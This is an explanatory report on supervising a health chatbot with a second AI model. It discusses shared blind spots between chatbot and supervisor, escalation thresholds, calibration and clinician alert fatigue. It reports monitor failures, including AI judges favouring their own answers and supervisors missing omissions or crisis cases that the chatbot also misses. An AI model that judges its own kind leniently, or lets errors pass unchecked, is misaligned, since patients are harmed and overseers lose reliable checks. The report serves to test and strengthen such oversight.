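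The researchers also used strong models as judges, treating the judges' answers as the correct ones. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because a wrong answer counts as right whenever the judge would have given it too. Similarly, a health chatbot's supervisor model could pass the antacid reply because it would also have suggested an antacid.

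Neither study measured φ, and neither result can go into the formula above. How often two models agree when both are wrong doesn't show how often both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs urgent care, there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree, whatever φ is. CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, and it changes with the models' confidence.

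### Newer results and medical tasks

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ between pairs of models, using nine models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the second follows from the first, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average φ was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Pairs from the same developer had a φ of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 average for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, had a φ of 0.60 despite coming from different developers.

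A clinic can't use the 0.39 either, because the conditional miss rate for a given φ depends on how often each model is wrong. Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the items, partly because people disagree about such sentences. For two models that are each wrong 32% of the time, a φ of 0.39 means a conditional miss rate of about 59%. In the chatbot example, the same φ would mean a rate of 92%.

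Models' errors also cluster on medical questions. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions and combined some of them into four groups of three. On average, all three members of a group chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of the questions. If three models erred independently, each on a fifth of the questions, all three would be wrong on only 0.8% of them and would seldom choose the same wrong answer. The dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, between 53% and 97% of the models chose an answer that a radiologist had labelled as plausibly causing meaningful harm.

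Asking one model several times offers little protection against errors. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers to each medical exam question from Qwen3-8B, a small model. All eight agreed at the first attempt on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them.

The pattern also appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

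Two results from 2026 look more reassuring. *LiveMedBench* (2026) listed the 100 medical cases on which each of several leading models did worst, then compared the lists. The average overlap, measured as the cases on both lists divided by the cases on either, was 0.24, which corresponds to two models sharing about 39 of their 100 worst cases. The researchers concluded that the failures are specific to each model, but in a benchmark of 1,000 cases, two lists chosen at random would share about ten.

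*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) is better evidence for using models from different developers, because it tested recent models on checking work. The errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. Even so, if the researchers calculated overlap the same way as *LiveMedBench*, two models that were each wrong on 10% of cases, with independent errors, would have an overlap of about 5%.

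#### Do judges favour their own medical answers?

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, for this preference. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. To separate preference from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Every model favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The preference was about half as large in simulated consultations.

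Adding the authors' names slightly weakened the preference, so it probably comes mainly from similar style or reasoning. The physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody knows yet whether the ones the models favoured were worse.

A gate compares each reply's score with a threshold rather than ranking replies. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher, out of 5, than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower. A related supervisor model may therefore be too lenient or too strict, and a deployer can only find out by testing the chatbot and supervisor it intends to use together.

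### Why the two models fail together

Some cases are hard for any system. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Language models have more in common than those programs did. Developers train them on much of the same text, so if that text treats chest discomfort after a rich meal as heartburn, a chatbot and its supervisor may both do the same. The risk of a shared error is higher if the two models have the same base model or are trained together, as Hippocratic AI did with Polaris.

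Both models may also lack the same information. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how much this matters with AI agents that look up results and place orders in medical records. Ghafouri made 416 copies of 193 correct runs, each with one error added, such as a dose ten times too high, an order for the wrong patient or a missing laboratory check. Six models assessed the correct and faulty versions separately. The main measure was how much more often they flagged faulty versions than correct ones, because a judge that flagged everything would otherwise appear excellent.

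Judges that received only the task and the final answer could not detect an error that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. A better model would not have caught these errors either, because the input was identical for the faulty run and the correct one. When the judges also received the agent's actions and the data the record system returned, they flagged these faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than correct ones, and false alarms fell to 7%. The judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and stronger models might do better with the full information.

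If the chatbot never asks whether a patient's pain spreads to the arm, a supervisor model that reads only the chat can detect the missing question, but it has no way to get the patient's answer.

The models may also look up the same faulty source. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a working model and a judge that agree because both rely on one outdated source. In a clinic, the source might be an old dosing guideline, or a medication list that leaves out a patient's blood thinner. Using a supervisor model from another developer would not prevent the error if both models still relied on that source.

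The chatbot's explanation can make its error harder to catch. When Ghafouri added the agent's written reasoning to the judges' input, the judges became 18 percentage points worse at detecting misreported values, such as a wrong laboratory result. Length may have a similar effect. Ansari and colleagues found that answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher, though they may also have been more complete.

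The order in which the two models answer also matters. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which clinicians and a language model both listed possible diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when the model answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. A supervisor model that only reads the chatbot's draft always answers second.

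### Running the test

The test needs a collection of errors made by the chatbot the clinic is going to use, with clinicians deciding what counts as an error. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checking model can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that the model it checks tends to make, and that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. A vendor's results on its own test messages therefore don't show whether the supervisor would miss this chatbot's errors.

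#### Collecting natural errors

Clinicians read a random sample of conversations, from a pilot or realistic test calls, without knowing which ones the supervisor model flagged. At least two should label each possible error independently, because a mistaken label can make both models look wrong when both were right. If the clinicians read only flagged conversations, they would never find the errors the supervisor missed, and the conditional miss rate (the share of the chatbot's errors that the supervisor misses) would come out as zero.

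They also need to read a lot of conversations. Estimating a rate r to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, requires about 1.96² × r(1 − r) ÷ m² errors. For a rate near 73% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.197 ÷ 0.0025, or about 300 errors. A chatbot that is wrong in 2% of conversations makes 300 errors in about 15,000 conversations. A clinician who spent five minutes on each conversation would need 1,250 hours to read them all.

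A smaller test can tell us very little. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), clinicians reviewed 72 answers that the researchers had selected because errors were likely. The selection was based on the type of question and instruction, never on the judge's verdict, which is the right way to save reading time. The clinicians still found only eight unsafe answers. The judge had flagged seven of them, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere between 47% and almost 100%.

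#### Planting errors

The most dangerous kinds of error may occur too rarely to test, so the clinic has to plant some in good conversations. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) gives useful rules for this. Each altered answer should contain exactly one error, the error should be able to change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and nothing in the wording should give it away. If the original answer states a dose twice, the clinic has to change both mentions to the same wrong dose, because otherwise the supervisor model could catch the contradiction without knowing the right dose.

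As in Ghafouri's design, the supervisor model should assess the original conversation and copies with harmless edits, as well as the altered conversation. The harmless edits help check that it isn't just reacting to the editing. The clinic should report natural and planted errors separately, since a planted error may be easier to find than one the chatbot made.

#### Calculating the rates

The supervisor model should run as it will in use, with the same inputs, threshold and time limit. The clinic then calculates the conditional miss rate, which is the number of missed errors divided by the total number of errors, for each type of error and for all the natural errors together. It also needs the share of good replies that the supervisor model flagged, because reducing the threshold can lower the conditional miss rate but cause more false alarms.

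Separate rates for each type of error matter because the overall figure can hide a type that the supervisor model almost never catches. Omissions are the most likely example. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLM judges find errors in a clinical note when they can compare it with a transcript of the consultation. Eight judge designs scored good and flawed versions of the same notes. They scored the flawed version lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would achieve 50%. For a chatbot, the corresponding errors are a question it didn't ask and a warning it left out.

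About 75 errors of one type are enough to estimate a rate near 73% to within 10 percentage points. To show that the supervisor model misses fewer than 5% of errors about heart symptoms, a clinic would need to test it on about 60 such errors, and the model would have to catch them all.

The clinic should also find out why the supervisor missed each error. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares AI judges with clinicians on medical chatbot answers, separates cases where the model finds no gap from cases where it finds the gap but rates the existing advice as sufficient. A lower threshold or clearer instructions might fix the second kind of miss, but they are unlikely to help when the model has not detected the problem.

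The clinic can also test whether the problem lies in the pairing by giving the supervisor model the same types of errors from an unrelated chatbot, with the threshold unchanged. If the supervisor misses 70% of its own chatbot's errors about urgency but 20% of the other chatbot's, it probably has the same blind spots as its own chatbot. If it misses 70% of both, it is a poor or lenient supervisor for any chatbot.

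#### Deciding whether the pair passes

Amoei and colleagues suggest setting a limit on shared errors in advance. They wrote their procedure for a clinician and a model, but the arithmetic is the same for two models. In their hypothetical example, one reader is wrong on 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the other on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many. A clinic might reject any pair whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors, with a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

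The confidence interval also has to stay below the limit. At these error rates, a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, so a small audit can reveal a bad pair but will rarely show that a good one meets the limit.

Whoever runs the test needs the outputs of both models. If different companies built the models, neither company may have both sets of outputs, so the clinic should settle in its contracts who will run the test and who will supply the data. An update to either model can change which errors they share, so the clinic has to repeat the test after every significant update.

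### What reduces shared errors

Choosing a supervisor model from another developer is easy, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Kohli found almost no benefit, and Kim and colleagues found a small one. However, the low overlap among recent models checking research and code suggests that some pairs differ more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a different kind of judge, models built to make decisions, and found that these made many of the same errors as ordinary language models.

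Pairing a model with a weaker one can sometimes work better than pairing it with a stronger one. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) gives the example of an exam question about transport in nerve cells. A mixed group of models with an average accuracy of 72% got it right, while a group of stronger GPT models, averaging 81%, got it wrong because most of them made the same error. The question was hand-picked, but across three datasets, one of them medical, choosing models for the information they added also worked better than choosing the most accurate ones. Medical training doesn't guarantee a better judge either. In Ghafouri's test, MedGemma did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

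Adding supervisor models helps less than it would if the models were independent. If n models have an average correlation of φ, their votes contain about as much information as those of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)φ) independent models. By that formula, Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and the ten in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.5. A deployer could instead let any single model block a reply. That would catch more errors, but a false alarm from any model would also block a reply.

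Giving the supervisor model different inputs from the chatbot's is more worthwhile, judging by the size of the effect in Ghafouri's study. The supervisor could receive the medication list directly from the pharmacy system, or the patient's original message alongside the chatbot's summary of it. It could also assess how urgent the message is before it receives the chatbot's draft answer, so that the draft can't influence its assessment. If its assessment differs from the chatbot's, the system can escalate the case.

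The supervisor model can also search for evidence against the draft. Wang and colleagues had a small model do this for the unanimous answers it had produced. Between 14.0% and 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, depending on the set of questions, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. This is a useful signal from a model checking its own work, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

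Fixed rules fail in different ways from language models. When Ghafouri combined the judges with a rule-based checker that could consult the full medical record, they caught 97% of the planted errors. That figure probably overstates how well the checker works. Ghafouri had used it to select the correct runs, so by design it raised no false alarms on them, and the planted errors included several kinds it checks for. Rules also work much better on orders with a drug code and a dose than on a patient's own words. A deployer should use them where a right answer can be written down, such as a maximum dose or a drug that a patient with a recorded allergy must not receive.

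Clinicians who read a random sample of conversations can find errors that both models miss. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compared physicians with language models on written cases. Physicians also made many errors, but different ones: when a model did not list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. The clinicians' review usually comes too late to help the patient in the conversation, but it keeps the estimate of the conditional miss rate up to date.

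### Is checking easier than answering?

A developer might object that much of this evidence comes from models answering questions, and that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Someone who can't solve a crossword clue may still see that a suggested word has too many letters. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that checking is easier for some tasks. If checking a health chatbot's answers is one of them, a supervisor model could catch errors that it would have made itself, even if it runs on the same base model as the chatbot.

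This is plausible for narrow questions. To stop the antacid reply, a supervisor model only has to establish that the man mentioned pressure in his chest and that the draft doesn't tell him to get urgent help. It can do this without diagnosing him. Fox and colleagues found that such questions help. Asking a judge whether anything was missing from a note barely worked. The judge did better when it first listed the facts from the consultation and then checked whether each was in the note. The two versions of this method detected 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% and 6.2% of the complete ones.

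Even the better version missed more than 60% of the flawed notes. Checking is also no easier than answering when both require knowledge the model lacks. A model that has learned the wrong maximum dose will approve a reply that gives that dose, however simple the question.

The objection is right that a related supervisor model can be worth having. In the example at the start, it still stops 54 of the chatbot's 200 errors. But that is fewer than the 180 a reader might expect from its 90% accuracy, and the clinic has to deal with 854 false alarms to stop those 54.

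## Setting the point at which a conversation goes to a human

The clinic can reduce those 854 false alarms by raising the supervisor model's threshold, but the model will then catch even fewer than 54 errors. Somebody has to decide how much clinician time one more caught error is worth. For some conversations, the clinic can decide in advance whether to send them to a human, without estimating any risk.

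### Fixed triggers and risk scores

A fixed trigger sends a conversation to a human whenever a listed event occurs. The list might include suicidal intent, chest pain, pregnancy and a request for a human. Suicidal intent and chest pain belong on it because missing even one case can be fatal. Pregnancy changes which drugs and symptoms are dangerous, and the developer may not have tested the chatbot on pregnant patients. In the Boston study of AMIE, Brodeur and colleagues excluded known pregnancies because of limits set by the hospital's ethics board, and mental health complaints because nobody had validated the system for them. A request for a human needs no risk estimate because the patient has already decided. Regulators may also require particular triggers, as Utah has done.

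Like any fixed rule, such a list is easy to check but covers only what someone thought to include. Even when the response to chest pain is fixed, a language model used to decide whether "pressure" counts as chest pain can fail to recognise the symptom.

A risk score is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a conversation needs a clinician. It can combine signs that wouldn't justify an alert on their own, such as the man's age and the way the pressure comes and goes. It can also put the most urgent cases at the top of a nurse's queue. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and the estimates may be wrong.

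Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online, used a word list and a risk score to find crises in patients' messages to their care teams. The system did not involve a chatbot. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. It first filtered out messages that contained none of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness". A simple statistical model then gave each remaining message a risk score, and crisis specialists reviewed those above a threshold. In October 2022 patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about 0.5% were crises. The word list removed all but 9,795. The model flagged 97.5% of the crises among these, and 66% of the messages it flagged were crises.

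Cerebral's model received only the messages that passed the list, so a gap in the list could hide a crisis. Messages with phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist" never reached the model. The list removed four crises according to the paper's analysis of missed crises, but 28 according to one of its tables. If 28 is right, the whole system caught about 93% of the known crises instead of 97%. Running fixed triggers alongside a risk score is safer, because either can then escalate a conversation.

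### The rule for risk scores

Let p be the probability that a conversation needs a clinician. C_miss is the cost of leaving such a conversation with the chatbot, and C_false is the cost of escalating one that didn't need it. Leaving the conversation with the chatbot has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. The system should therefore escalate when

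p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives p × (C_miss + C_false) > C_false, so the rule is to escalate when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. The same formula gives the relative harms implied by a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because 1 ÷ (1 + 4) is 20%.

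The threshold depends only on how many times worse it is to miss a crisis than to review a false alarm, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a life. Cerebral asked six people, including clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After a discussion they settled on 20, which corresponds to a threshold of 1 ÷ 21, or a 4.8% probability of a crisis.

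If a clinician takes five minutes to review a false alarm, a ratio of 99 means the clinic would accept up to eight and a quarter hours of review to prevent one miss. That is very little for a man who may be having a heart attack. A ratio of 999 would allow 83 hours and lower the threshold to 0.1%. For a question about a mild rash, even 20 false alarms per prevented miss might be too many. The clinic therefore needs a separate threshold for each kind of danger. It may also need separate thresholds for different actions, since showing a patient an emergency number unnecessarily is much less of a burden than waking a doctor unnecessarily.

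The rule also assumes that C_false is the same for every false alarm. Once alerts fill the nurses' shift, each additional one delays a patient who is already waiting, and reviewers become less attentive as false alarms accumulate. C_false then rises with the number of alerts.

### Why the scores need calibration

A model is calibrated if its estimated risks match the observed rates. For example, roughly one in 100 conversations with a score of about 1% should need a clinician. The rule fails without calibration because it uses the score as a probability.

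If a supervisor model's risk scores are all five times too low, a conversation with a true risk of 3% scores 0.6% and would not be sent to a human at a threshold of 1%. The model may still rank every conversation in the right order, and a test that measures only ranking would not detect the problem. *Calibration* reports that researchers check whether risk estimates are reliable far less often than they check how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients. The percentage a language model gives when asked for one is not necessarily a calibrated probability.

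A threshold can be misleading about how its designers weighed misses against false alarms. Cerebral's team counted a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold of 4.8% if the model's scores are calibrated. The team used 1% because that threshold gave the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms on labelled messages. Almost a third of the training messages were crises, because the team had deliberately added more of them, and a model trained on such a mixture tends to overestimate risk in ordinary use. Anyone who assumed that the scores were calibrated would conclude from the 1% that Cerebral considered a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

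To check calibration, the clinic groups labelled conversations by score and counts how many in each group needed a clinician. This takes a lot of data at low thresholds. If ten of 1,000 conversations with scores near 1% needed a clinician, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the scores are too high or too low, the clinic can correct them using the labelled conversations, or choose the threshold with the lowest total cost, as Cerebral did.

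Either method needs conversations that resemble those in daily use. On Cerebral's earlier test messages, about a third of them crises, the model flagged 88% of the harmless messages. In live use it flagged only 3%, even though the threshold was the same and the live count covered only messages that had passed the word list. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the test set, in which many of the harmless messages came from patients in the week before a crisis and were harder to tell from crisis messages.

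### One service at two thresholds

In an illustrative service, a chatbot has 100,000 conversations with patients each day, and 500 of those conversations need a clinician. The supervisor model can run at a lower threshold, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, or a higher one, with 75% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

At the lower threshold, the model flags 450 of the 500 conversations that need a clinician. It also flags 5% of the other 99,500, which is 4,975 false alarms. The table compares this with the higher threshold, assuming a clinician spends five minutes on each alert.

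| Per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Justified alerts | 450 | 375 |
| False alarms | 4,975 | 995 |
| All alerts | 5,425 | 1,370 |
| Share of alerts justified | 8% | 27% |
| Missed patients | 50 | 125 |
| Clinician hours | 452 | 114 |

The lower threshold would need 57 clinicians a day working eight-hour shifts without breaks, and the higher one would need 15. The lower threshold would catch 75 more patients but take 338 more clinician hours, or about four and a half hours for each additional patient.

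The two columns also show which threshold suits each ratio. The lower threshold adds 3,980 false alarms and prevents 75 misses, or about 53 false alarms for each miss prevented. If the clinic considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the lower threshold is better. With Cerebral's ratio of 20, the higher threshold is better, even though it misses 125 patients a day. A clinic that can't accept that number should reconsider its ratio before it approves the threshold.

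Moving the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other, while a better supervisor model could reduce both. The table is also based on the assumption that a clinician who receives a justified alert always recognises the danger and reaches the patient in time.

### What a threshold on single messages misses

Risk can build up over a conversation in which no single message is alarming. Cerebral's model scored each message separately. One patient wrote "I used to want things, now I don't want anything" shortly before a crisis, but that message did not itself count as a crisis. A supervisor model that receives the whole conversation can compare such a message with earlier ones about sleep, money or medication.

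Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If a model has 99% specificity on each message and checks 20 messages in a harmless conversation, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, assuming independent errors. The clinic should measure sensitivity and specificity over whole conversations, because a vendor's figures for single messages may greatly understate the number of alerts.

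A score can't reflect a symptom that nobody has mentioned. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did much worse when people supplied the information. People left out details or misinterpreted the answers, and the model sometimes focused too narrowly on one term. For a few dangerous complaints, the clinic can set the system to escalate when information is missing, whatever the score. For example, it would escalate if a patient mentioned chest pressure but didn't answer when the chatbot asked whether it spread to the arm.

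Escalation also takes time. At Cerebral, the median time from a patient's message to a specialist's review was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day, compared with an average of more than nine hours before the system was introduced. Nearly all of the delay came from the software, which collected new messages only every ten minutes. Specialists usually responded within about a minute of an alert, so running the software more often would have saved much more time than hiring more specialists.

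Even eight minutes is too long for the man with chest pressure to wait for instructions, so the chatbot should tell him to call an ambulance at the same moment as it alerts the nurse. At ten in the evening there may be no nurse on duty, and lowering the threshold would not get him one. The clinic has to arrange cover, such as an on-call service, or stop the chatbot from handling conversations that would need a clinician at that hour. In either case, the chatbot should still give the emergency instruction.

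### Modelling the path to a human

In most systems, several decisions come before an alert reaches a human. *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026) models these decisions as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a system in which each action brings a reward or penalty and affects which state comes next.

In one example, a worker agent first checks a chatbot's reply for medical safety by labelling it safe, unsafe or uncertain several times. The reply passes if most of the labels are "safe". Otherwise, a triage agent sends the case to a risk agent or a legal agent, which can settle it or send it to a human. Cases never return to an earlier agent, so each one is marked safe, unsafe or for human review within three steps.

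The model can include a penalty for errors, for human review and for delay at each step. A clinic could set its own penalty for a miss and calculate the best rule for every agent. In Joshi and Rudow's experiment, each agent instead followed a fixed majority vote. They tested the system on 112 replies about suicide and self-harm, 44 of them labelled unsafe, and ran every version five times. All the agents used GPT-5. The table gives averages per run.

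| | Single agent | Several agents, one vote each | Several agents, five votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.3% |
| Cases sent to a human | 17.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Unsafe replies passed as safe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Safe replies labelled unsafe | 14.8 | 11.2 | 12.0 |

Joshi and Rudow present the higher accuracy and the 85-fold drop in human review as improvements. But judging by the counts, they appear to have scored every case sent to a human as a wrong answer, which would mean that most of the gain came from sending fewer cases to humans. The average number of unsafe replies that got through rose from 0.2 to 1.0, though with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

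The two systems can also be compared by giving each outcome a weight and adding up the results, with a lower total being better. Suppose each human review and each safe reply labelled unsafe has a weight of 1, and each unsafe reply that passes has a weight of 99. The single agent then totals 17.2 + 14.8 + 0.2 × 99, or about 52 per run, and the one-vote system totals about 110. If an unsafe reply that passes has a weight of only 20, the totals are 36 and 31, and the one-vote system is slightly better. A vendor's claim to have reduced human review is therefore of little use without the number of additional unsafe replies that passed.

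Counting votes is also only a rough substitute for a calibrated estimate of risk. Five votes can measure risk only in steps of 20%, so a clinic that wants a threshold of 1% would have to escalate after a single dissenting vote, and it would still miss the cases where all five votes were wrong. Joshi and Rudow reran some of the misjudged cases with 25 votes, and no unsafe reply passed. They estimate that escalating after two dissenting votes out of five, a threshold of 0.4, would work as well. They had already seen the system fail on those cases, so a clinic would need to test the new threshold on others.

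### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and two days later researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how it directed patients to care. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used 30 scenarios written by clinicians, each with and without objective findings such as blood results. The researchers ran each of the resulting 60 cases in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. In each of its 960 responses, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department at once. Three physicians had set the correct levels.

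The widely reported failure rate of 51.6% comes from 33 failures in 64 emergency responses. All 64 responses were to four cases of either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In one case, the chatbot identified a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. In 128 responses about a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot never recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It also sent patients to a doctor in 83 of 128 responses to cases where home care was enough, though never to the emergency department.

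The results for crisis messages are more worrying for anyone who relies on fixed triggers. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, but the banner appeared in only four of the researchers' 14 cases with suicidal thoughts. In one case, the patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of this case without blood results and in none of the 16 with normal ones. Normal blood results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so they shouldn't affect a trigger. A clinic can run the same kind of test before launch by adding normal results or a relative's reassurance to messages that should escalate, then checking that they still do.

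#### OpenAI's reply and later tests

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The retest in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* partly supports this objection. On the same four emergency cases, six general models failed 50% of the time in free text, but 21% of the time when they had to answer the same patient-style message with a single letter. Across all the cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report, such as a glucose reading. A one-message test can't show what the chatbot would have recommended after the patient replied.

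The physician who audited the retest also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. But the retest doesn't rule out problems with ChatGPT Health, because the researchers couldn't access the product in their region and didn't test the crisis banner. When the asthma case included no measurements, most of the models' responses in every format still recommended less than emergency care. The 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often patients with emergencies receive bad advice, but the banner's failures don't depend on how urgency advice is scored.

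In May 2026, OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, available to all free users of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published the following month, physicians found that the model missed fewer warning signs and referrals than older models, and fewer than physicians who had written their own answers. OpenAI did not report repeating the Mount Sinai test there.

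Independent tests of newer models have had mixed results. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Large language models for late-life depression* found a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 ChatGPT answers, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three models recognised every urgent case but sometimes recommended too much urgency for milder ones. A clinic can't use an average of these results to set its threshold, because the rates depend on the condition and on how the researchers defined an error.

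### Who should choose the threshold

The clinic pays for the alerts and patients suffer the consequences of the misses, so a manager who sets the threshold alone can save money by accepting more misses. A developer's default setting is also a problem, because the developer doesn't know how many clinicians are on duty or how ill the patients are. Cerebral involved clinicians and business leaders, but its paper lists no patients among those surveyed. Patients may want a different balance between alerts and misses. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds for the same decision.

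A senior clinician who is responsible for patient safety and can refuse a launch should probably set the threshold. Patient representatives should help decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and the developer should supply the evidence on calibration. The finance department can say how many clinician hours it will fund. If those hours don't cover the alerts, the clinic should limit the chatbot to fewer patients or topics until they do, instead of raising the threshold.

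When the clinic sets a threshold, it should record:

- the threshold for each kind of danger, the fixed triggers, the date and the versions of both models
- the cost ratio, who proposed it and who approved the threshold
- how staff selected and labelled the test conversations, and how well the scores matched the outcomes
- the expected number of alerts, clinician hours and missed patients per day
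- who answers alerts at each hour, and what the patient sees if nobody answers
- the results that would require a new decision, such as more misses than expected.

Every later change to the threshold, even one that lasts a single busy night, needs a record of the old and new values, the reason and the name of the person who approved it. The record should also give the expected effect on patients. In the service with 100,000 conversations, the entry for moving to the higher threshold would read "338 fewer clinician hours and 75 more missed patients a day".

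## Keeping human reviewers from overlooking alerts

The figure of 75 more missed patients is right only if clinicians act on every justified alert. People who receive hundreds of alerts, most of them false alarms, tend to dismiss them faster and with less thought, so they also dismiss some justified ones. Hospitals had this problem, known as alert fatigue, long before chatbots.

### Drug warnings and bedside alarms

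When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, age, kidney function and other medicines, and warns the doctor of any conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined earlier studies of drug interaction warnings and found that clinicians had overridden 79.8% of them, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

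Overriding a drug interaction alert isn't always a mistake, since the patient may have taken the two drugs together for years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of several kinds of alert. Depending on the study, pharmacists and other clinicians judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The newer review by O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similarly wide range, from 3.2% to more than 90% of overrides inappropriate.

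The override rate alone is a poor measure of whether clinicians are right to dismiss alerts. In one intensive care study in the 2020 review, clinicians overrode 97.1% of the warnings about kidney function and only 2.3% of those about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Yet 87.5% of the kidney overrides were appropriate, compared with 14.3% of the overrides of warnings about older patients.

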